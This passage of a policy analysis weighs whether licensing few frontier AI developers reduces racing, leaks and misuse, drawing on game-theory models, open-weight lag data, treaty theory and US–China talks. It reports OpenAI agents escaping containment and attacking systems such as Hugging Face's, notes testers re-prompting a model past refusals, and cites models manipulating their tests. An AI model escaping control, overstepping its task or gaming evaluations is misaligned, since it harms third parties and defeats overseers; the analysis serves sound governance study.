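The models leave out other reasons a single project might rush, such as a government deadline or fear of a secret programme abroad. They also leave out incompetence and what a project without competitors might do with its power. Some joint projects would still have competitors. Belfield's allied partnership, for example, would face a Chinese rival until the two sides reached an agreement, so it could replace a race among companies with one between states.

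However, the labs may not need to merge. The 6% in Gan's table comes from labs that stay separate and obey one limit on the share of compute they spend on research. Two licensed companies could do the same if the licence capped their speed. Most of the licence conditions Smith proposed concern security, testing and monitoring rather than speed. When Gan raised every lab's spending on safety from 5% to 25% of compute but did not limit speed, three labs raced faster and the risk fell only to 53.6%, about what removing one lab would achieve. Under a speed limit, the same safety spending reduced the risk to 4.1%. A limit would also need policing, since a lab could still improve its chances by secretly breaking it.

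### The pauses and pacing pledges of 2026

In 2026 the leading companies showed some restraint without a licensing requirement. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before giving a limited group of users access. OpenAI's agents had been behaving in ways the company did not intend, and some had escaped containment and carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their tasks.

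The pause fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which firms slow down once the risk looks high enough. But a company might also pause any faulty product, whatever its rivals were doing. Two weeks is short even in an 18-month takeoff, so the pause cannot show whether OpenAI would accept a delay that made it lose the lead.

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that the industry should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sounds Alarm Over Pace Of AI Development* points out that he was not asking for a full stop or a moratorium on training. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the plan as independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among laboratories in democracies, and eventually some coordination that includes China. Anthropic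 committed to the first step.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei had asked for antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, but Altman wrote the next day that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors, but he wanted open and closed models to thrive together and did not want "a handful of entities" to control the technology.

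The heads of several competing companies can agree in public within days. Self-interest easily explains some of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay in front. But in Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader waits while its rival catches up, so it would give up much more by agreeing.

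The models also give different predictions about the effect of the promise on evaluators. If evaluators let companies learn how far their rivals have got, Fudenberg and Koh would expect pacing to become easier, while Emery-Xu and colleagues would expect more danger if the companies turned out to be level and the race was highly decisive. If the evaluators report only on safety, neither result applies directly.

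The companies later signed something narrower than what they had endorsed. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, and a pledge by one lab alone would do somewhat better. If one of three labs cut its research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

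We can learn little from these months about how the number of developers affects safety, because that number did not change. Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier, which might explain how quickly their heads agreed. But leaders of companies further back also agreed, and there is no comparable industry with twenty frontier developers to show whether agreement would have failed with more competitors. Evidence on lasting restraint is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there was limited evidence that such measures work over the long term.

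Governments were competing too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. An international licensing regime would need the consent of both the American and Chinese governments, and in September neither accepted the pace that the American companies had endorsed.

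## How the number of developers affects leaks, misuse and the spread of capability

Racing is one reason to want fewer developers. Another is that any company holding a dangerous model may publish its weights, lose them to a thief, or sell access to somebody who misuses it. Having fewer such companies reduces these risks, but only until outsiders can get an equally good model elsewhere, which in 2026 has often taken about half a year.

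### More holders, more chances of release

Suppose n developers each hold a model nobody should publish, and each has a probability p of letting it out in a given year. The chance that none of them lets it out is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, that chance is 5.9% with three developers, 19.9% with eleven (roughly the number near the frontier in late 2026) and 45.5% with thirty.

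The formula comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), which models honest mistakes rather than theft. Each holder wants to publish only if publication would do more good than harm, but misjudges the balance by a random amount. Even if the average judgement is sound, the most optimistic holder decides the outcome for everyone. If the true net harm equals one standard deviation of these errors, a single holder publishes wrongly 16% of the time, and with four holders the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. A p of 2% corresponds to a net harm of about two standard deviations, where publication is more obviously a bad idea. Extra holders therefore matter most in borderline cases, where sensible people could disagree about whether to publish.

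The calculation assumes that the holders' failures are independent, but they may not be. If thirty companies all relied on the same flawed security software, they could all lose their weights to the same attack, and in the extreme case thirty holders would be no riskier than one. The number of holders could also change p. Thieves with only three targets can put more effort into each, although p would have to rise from 2% to about 18% before three holders leaked as often as thirty. Having more holders could also raise p, because the thirtieth-best developer probably has worse security than the third-best, and a thief can choose the weakest.

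Assuming that every holder has the same p is probably a bigger problem. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish weights as a business strategy, so for many of their models p is close to 100%. Licensing even one such company brings the total close to 100%, however few others hold licences. In that case, whether the licence forbids publication matters more than how many companies hold one.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that holders share information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone (in one version of the model with four holders, an estimated benefit of at least one standard deviation) or defer to an institution that decides for all of them. They did not conclude that there should be fewer holders. There is some doubt about how often deference is wise, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does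 not clearly favour it. A publication ban that bound thirty developers would address honest misjudgement without excluding anyone. It would do nothing about theft, which is a stronger reason to limit the number of developers.

A short list of holders also lowers risk less over time than the yearly figures suggest. If each holder runs a 2% risk every year, three holders reach the same 45.5% cumulative risk after ten years that thirty holders reach after one. A secret can come out even if no holder releases it. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it.

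### How cheaper training erodes a lead

Outsiders can work out how to build an AI model too, and every year they need less money to do it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break the process into two steps. Money buys computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware, and operations buy performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. Both rates improve, with two results:

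- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance each year, and this helps the leaders as well.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As older capabilities got cheaper, leading developers spent more to train more capable models. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

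The biggest spender is the first to reach a dangerous capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. A mid-sized company reaches it next, and eventually so does a person with a modest budget. By then the biggest spender has a more capable system. If all budgets stay fixed and everyone learns the same methods, the leader keeps its advantage. That advantage grows if the leader raises its spending or hides its methods, and shrinks if performance nears a level beyond which improvement is of little use.

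Under licensing, then, a few developers could stay ahead for a long time without keeping any particular capability to themselves for long. That could reassure a government that wants its companies to lead, but not one that worries about terrorists and a specific kind of attack. Some dangerous tools may never need a frontier training run. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

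Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how fast the access effect works. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, surveys estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Including their error bars, the estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's own guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold in an earlier study of 2012–2023. A commenter on LessWrong thought the MIRI estimate was too high.

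A thousandfold reduction would bring a run on 100,000 chips, about the scale Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra, down to 100. The time this takes depends heavily on which estimate is right:

| Yearly reduction in compute | Basis | Time to a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the Epoch AI author's range | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Estimate for 2012–2023, cited by MIRI | 6.3 years |
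| 10-fold | The Epoch AI author's best guess | 3 years |
| 50-fold | High end of the same range | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest figure | 1.7 years |

Cheaper hardware would shorten all these times, but secrecy would lengthen them, because followers have to learn the better methods first and frontier companies now publish few of theirs.

The estimates vary so much mainly because the data are poor. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, and each benchmark becomes too easy for new models within a few years, so trends are often based on only a few data points. Most estimates also omit improvements in post-training.

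The efficiency gains from better algorithms may depend on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than hardware alone delivered. If that's right, hobbyists benefit much less than the headline figures imply. This is less reassuring about excluded states, because their companies could afford runs of 10²³ FLOP, where the estimated gains are large. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude.

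Followers can also save compute by distilling a leader's model, which means training their own model on its outputs. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities using 3% of the original compute. The licensed group would usually compensate excluded states for giving up training by selling them access to the best models, but that access also gives their developers outputs to train on.

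### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight releases show both effects. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but by then OpenAI had released better models than GPT-5.

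Epoch found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured the lag on each day by counting back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The true gap may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

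A general score is a poor measure of any one danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyberattack skills directly, and in July 2026 its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than short tasks.

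Other measurements are similar. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months in cyber capability, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. These lags may grow. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be the best open-weight model yet, but still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

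A model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Safeguards are little obstacle to misuse. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them.

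A regime that restricts frontier training but not publication therefore has a large gap. If a licensed developer publishes its model, the capability spreads at once. If none does, open-weight developers can still train models six months behind the best one without a licence, because that is not frontier training, and the capability reaches the public half a year late. Current policy has a similar gap. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones.

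A fixed limit would catch more. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MAGIC and the draft treaty would have stopped it. But if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a developer could reach the same capability under the limit about nine months later. If it halves each year, that would take about two and a half years. The regime would therefore have to keep lowering its limit even if no state trained in secret.

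The lags were also measured while Chinese companies could train and publish what they liked. Cutting off their chips and banning publication would presumably lengthen the lags, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Using the lead to build defences

If the lead is temporary, one response is to use it to prepare, as Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Policies aimed at the frontier, such as limits on training runs, are easier to enforce than policies aimed at a fixed capability. This is because a fixed capability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid, needs less compute each year. Keeping it from terrorists indefinitely would be like controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner expects such a regime to be invasive and ineffective.

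Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to help hospitals and utilities repair their software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. She doesn't oppose all restriction, and welcomes anything that delays the spread a little, including keeping new models closed at first, because it lengthens the buffer. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling what gets built and where it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

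Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that a few months is not enough time to prepare defences. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, and that the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. Cyber defenders may at least patch some flaws in four to seven months, but building vaccine factories and disease monitoring would surely take longer. For some weapons, there may be no adequate defence even with a better model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, and they want governments to be ready to restrict such capabilities early.

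Toner concedes a good deal of this. If AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, she thinks the odds are poor. When she pressed supporters of nonproliferation, she found that many wanted only to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders a head start, which is close to her own position. Some want more than that. A commenter under *How powerful AIs get cheap*, another LessWrong post, hopes that the United States and China will agree that only they may develop dangerous AI, but admits that this seems unlikely for now.

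The remaining disagreement is largely about which danger matters most. Toner's argument covers people who misuse AI. It explicitly excludes systems that escape human control, because she has much less faith in adaptation there. Someone who mainly fears loss of control can accept everything she says about terrorists and still want only a few developers at the frontier. For misuse alone, her argument seems stronger, because limiting the number of developers can delay a capability's arrival but can't prevent it.

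Her approach makes access to the leading models more important for excluded states. A buffer is most useful to defenders who can test their systems with the best closed models before attackers get an open equivalent. If the licensed group kept those models for its own banks and power companies, everyone else would face the same attacks at the same time with less preparation. Open-weight models can partly make up for this. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A ban on publishing weights would remove that option, so excluded states would have reason to ask for guaranteed access to defensive tools before agreeing to the ban.

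## Why small groups of states agree and verify more easily

Supporters of a small licensed group would begin with a few states that can agree on strict rules quickly and check each other's compliance, rather than wait for 193 governments. Research on treaties gives some support for this approach, but mostly for small groups of states that already want strict rules. Any regime would need both the United States and China, which have so far agreed on very little.

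### Broad agreements and deep ones

An agreement is broad if many states join it and deep if it makes them do much that they would not have done anyway. Adding reluctant members tends to make it shallower. Suppose three states want developers to test a frontier model for 12, 10 and 8 months before release. Under majority voting, they settle on the middle value, 10. Then four more states join. One wants two months, one wants one month and two want no required testing. The middle value is now two months. If all seven must agree, no testing will be required.

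George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that a group founded by the keenest states, which admits others later, can maintain deeper cooperation than a group of the same size that admitted everyone at the start. In the example, the three founders could set the period at 10 months and require a two-thirds vote to change it. If the states that want two months and one month then joined, three of the five members would prefer a shorter period, but they would fall short of two-thirds, so it would stay at 10 months. If all five had voted at the founding, they would have settled on eight months.

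Michael Gilligan (2004) found a bigger exception in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* The trade-off exists only if every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can promise a little without lowering what the others promise. The founders can keep testing for 10 months while the newcomers test for one or two, which is better than if the newcomers had stayed out.

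A tiered licensing treaty could require states that host frontier developers to accept resident inspectors, testing rules and perhaps a limit on the speed of AI development, and require the rest to register their large data centres and refuse to host unlicensed training runs. Kenya could then sign without weakening the rules for OpenAI. The wish for strict rules is therefore a poor reason to exclude states from the treaty, because they can be given different duties instead.

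Gilligan's result fits licensing imperfectly. In his model, a reluctant state takes on a lighter duty, but licensing would forbid most states to do something the licensed group may do, and they might not see that as lighter. Even a small cut in pollution by a reluctant state helps everyone, whereas a state with lax rules on frontier training could attract developers that want to escape strict ones, and a disaster there could hurt everybody. Giving states different obligations looks workable for those with no frontier developers, but it does not solve the problem of a capable state that wants weak rules.

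### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

No world government can force a state to keep its promises, so an agreement lasts only if no member gains by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) worked out how many states such an agreement can include.

In a simple version of his model, every unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to each country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. Members of an agreement take account of the benefit to each other, so if there are n members, each cuts n units. With ten identical countries, the payoffs are:

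| Members | Total cut | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

All ten countries would do far better with a full agreement than with none. But a country that left it would raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5, because the other nine would still be making large cuts. Countries keep leaving until three members remain. At that point, a member would get 11.5 whether it stayed or left, and an outsider that joined would drop from 15.5 to 14. The three-member agreement achieves only about 12% of the possible gain.

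In other versions of the model, where each further cut is worth less than the last, larger agreements can hold. Barrett found that they hold only when cooperation adds little, because the countries would have made most of the cuts anyway.

Slowing frontier AI has a similar structure, because every state gets the safety while those that slow down bear the burden. However, few states have a frontier programme to slow. In the model, an agreement among all countries is stable if there are only two or three of them, though barely so with three, because a member would do equally well by leaving. This is a good argument for a small group, but it weakens as South Korea, France and others become capable of frontier training.

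Outsiders may also behave worse than in Barrett's model, where they benefit from other countries' cuts. An AI developer outside the agreement could use the pause to take the lead. Members could discourage this by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. In the ten-country example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full agreement, so its loss from that penalty would have to be greater than 31.5.

### The cost of inspecting few sites

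Suppose an agency can inspect 10 data centres a month, chosen at random, and an illegal training run lasts five months. If there are 10 sites, inspectors visit all of them every month. With 20 sites, there is a 3% chance that they never visit the site of the illegal run before it ends. With 100 sites, the chance is 59%.

More sites also produce more false alarms. If each site has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, 10 sites produce about one a year and 500 produce 60, any of which could become a diplomatic quarrel. A short list of approved sites also makes violations easier to recognise, because a frontier run anywhere else is a violation by definition, while at a licensed site inspectors have to work out whether the run follows the rules.

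Licensing fewer developers does not guarantee fewer sites to inspect. One company can spread its training over several data centres, and post-training can use the same chips used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors might therefore need access to many buildings not described as training sites. Most of those buildings are in two countries, so few governments would have to admit inspectors. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites, which could be anywhere.

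### The countries that control the chip supply

States that make essential parts of the chip supply chain can limit training in countries that never signed anything. At several steps, there are very few suppliers:

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Mirrors for extreme ultraviolet machines | One: Zeiss | Germany |
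| Extreme ultraviolet machines | One: ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of advanced logic chips | One makes almost all: TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |

Of the companies in this table, only the American ones are based in a state that would be sure of a place in the licensed group. A regime that used the supply chain to exclude South Korea from frontier training would need South Korea's help with memory chips. The Netherlands and Germany would be in a similar position. Taiwan is a harder case because a chip agreement could hardly work without it, but China claims it as its territory and it has no seat at the UN.

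The United States can do a good deal alone, including changing what data-centre owners in other countries can buy. Its November 2026 rule against Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad took effect three days after it was announced. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the rule requires licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

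This power has limits, and using it can weaken it. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. But Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Chips also get past the controls. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips.

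China can respond to chip controls with export controls of its own. When the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths the next month, and both sides then shelved their measures. China also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An analyst quoted by CNA expects that a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would cross a Chinese red line. Chip controls may therefore be a risky way to make China accept a treaty, even if they work well against Brazil.

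### The United States and China as a group of two

The smallest group that could restrain most frontier training is the United States and China. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The two governments would use it to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a separate channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

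The American government did not present its dialogue with China as the start of a wider regime. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Before the two presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he hoped to build the incident channel and compare standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). The results were vaguer than he had hoped. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to China's official account, Xi asked the two countries to keep AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation, but the account describes no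 specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on at least "minimum guardrails", without discussing what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent gave the only concrete example, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

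Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither side seems to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Three summits in one year produced a forum, a channel with no public rules and an oral understanding about weapons. The understanding resembles the agreements that Barrett's model predicts will be easy, since presumably neither president wanted a machine to start a war. It could become more demanding if the two governments defined its terms. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure may rely on a machine's recommendation unless the limits are clear.

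The agreement is not deep, even though it has only two parties. Downs and colleagues recommended starting with the keenest states, but a group meant to restrain frontier AI has to include the most capable ones, keen or not. Canada would be an eager founder. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But a treaty among Canada and other willing countries would not restrain the leading developers.

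Some narrower bargains look more achievable. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments need to agree only on what would count as a catastrophe. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models trying to manipulate their tests, and commit to slowing particular kinds of work if those signs appeared. Each would still need a way to detect cheating by the other.

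Some on the Chinese side are interested in this. At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts rejected American company heads' calls for a slowdown but favoured cooperation on safety, according to the Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* from DonanımHaber. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested following the model of civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Beijing has also proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools capable of hacking, so it too sees a reason to limit the spread of certain capabilities.

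### What two powers could settle and what needs others

The United States and China could settle many issues without any other state's agreement. They could limit how fast their own companies train models, allow inspections of each other's laboratories, define which incidents to report and stop their developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. These measures would cover ten of the eleven developers near the frontier, all except Mistral. Other states could not prevent such a duopoly, though many might object to it.

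A ban on everyone else would involve thirteen governments besides the two powers. The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea oversee companies that dominate steps in the chip supply chain. France, Britain, Canada, Israel and, again, South Korea have developers within a year of the frontier and would have to stop them. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil host or could host data centres where foreign companies might train. Japan, which supplies many chipmaking materials and machines, probably belongs on the list as well.

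An agreement among about fifteen governments would still be much easier to negotiate than one among 193. The thirteen could each demand something in return for their help, such as access to models, a vote or a licence for one of their own companies. Most other states have little that the regime would need, so they would have little bargaining power, and the founders could leave them out without losing much at first.

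## Who can hold the licensed developers and their governments to account

States excluded from a licensing regime would still be affected by it. Suppose a licensed company raises its prices, withdraws a model or loses control of an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers. An excluded state's options would depend on how much power the restriction had given the licensed group and who else could check that power.

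### How a restriction on entry creates political power

A company with the best model does not automatically have power over its customers. If OpenAI's terms are bad, a bank in Nairobi can switch to Google or download a model from Moonshot, and if no supplier suits it, someone may start a new one. A limit on licences would keep new suppliers out of the market, and the bank could no longer download a model if publishing weights were banned. It would have to choose from a handful of companies that all need the goodwill of one or two governments to keep their licences.

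*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research group Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which the United States merges all Western AGI development into one project or shuts down every project except the leader. The remaining project would gather more resources, while fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to spot malpractice and a reason to expose it. With no competitor to take its customers, it would have less incentive to sell its best systems. It would probably also grow closer to the American government, since the president can pay more attention to one project than to six.

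Several licensed developers would still compete, so these effects would be weaker. But competition does not quite guarantee access. In the LessWrong discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one participant describes a scenario, which they concede is unlikely, where companies might all prefer that nobody sells. In their example, preparing a model for sale costs $10 million and a sole seller would earn $100 million, but if several companies sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model and each loses its $10 million. A more realistic worry from the same discussion is that a monopolist would sell weaker models at a large markup and keep the best one to extend its lead.

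The licensed group could promise excluded states access to its AI, but Forethought points out that such promises are easier to reverse than competition. A company in an open market sells because it would otherwise lose business, whereas access in a closed market depends on policy. If the policy changed, an excluded state that had shut its own laboratories could not quickly replace what it lost.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. To prevent one project from becoming that powerful, Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to models close to the best, and a requirement that the leader sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they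 were extra chips.) If algorithms improve tenfold a year, this requirement would limit the leader's advantage over those developers to about a year. But more developers would then hold the weights, and the requirement would help only companies permitted to hold them.

### Seven accountability mechanisms

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they have met it and penalise them if they have not. Accountability applies after someone has acted, whereas a veto stops an action in advance.

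There are two views of who has the right to hold the powerful to account. The delegation model gives it to those who granted the power, and the participation model gives it to those whom the power affects. If the United States licensed OpenAI, delegation would make the company answerable to the US government, and the government answerable to American voters. Kenya would have no claim on either. Participation would give Kenya a claim, but it is hard to apply globally. OPEC's decisions affect everyone who buys petrol, but few people would conclude that all of them should take part in its meetings.

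Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that operate in world politics. Here is how much use each would be to an excluded state with no seat in the licensing regime:

| Mechanism | How it works | Against a licensed developer | Against its host government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors dismiss or restrict subordinates | None, since only the company's own leaders can do this | None |
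| Supervisory | One organisation oversees another, as states oversee the World Bank | None, unless an international agency issues licences and gives the state a vote | None, unless the host accepts such an agency's authority |
| Fiscal | Funders withhold money | Little, unless the state is a large investor | None against a great power |
| Legal | Courts penalise those who break rules | Some, where the company has staff, sales or assets in the country | Little, unless the host accepts a court's jurisdiction |
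| Market | Investors and customers go elsewhere | Some, if there is another supplier | Little |
| Peer | Similar organisations refuse to cooperate | Little, because a developer's peers are other developers | Some, if the state has allies or something the host needs |
| Reputational | Public criticism damages standing | Some, especially for a well-known brand | Some, but a great power can ignore it |

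The first four mechanisms rely heavily on delegated authority, so an excluded state would mostly lack them. Domestic law is the main exception. Australia or Brazil can fine a company that does business there, but the company might leave, and a country whose hospitals run on its models may not want to risk that. Licensing would also weaken market accountability, one of the few mechanisms small states can use against firms. A country can boycott one developer while others remain, but boycotting the whole licensed group would mean going without frontier AI.

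Great powers are harder to hold to account than companies. Grant and Keohane found that only peer and reputational accountability applied to them consistently, and neither is strong. The United States attacked Iraq in 2003 even though France, Germany and Russia denied the attack's legitimacy. The main exception at the time was the World Trade Organization, whose rulings bound even powerful members. That exception has weakened since the organization's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

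International organisations are more accountable than their critics suppose, because states supervise and fund them. An excluded state might therefore do better if an international agency issued the licences, but only if the state had real influence over that agency. At the World Bank, votes depend on financial contributions, and Grant and Keohane cite its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an official who had to leave after antagonising the American government. The draft treaty's council, with ten elected members and no vetoes, would give excluded states a much better chance of exercising oversight.

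An informal arrangement between American and Chinese officials would probably be the worst case for accountability. Grant and Keohane rate such networks as weakly constrained because it is often unclear who authorised them and the public sees little of what they do. Members with different interests can restrain each other, but they can also collude against outsiders. The two governments have good reason to expose each other's failures, but both might still prefer that nobody else train frontier models.

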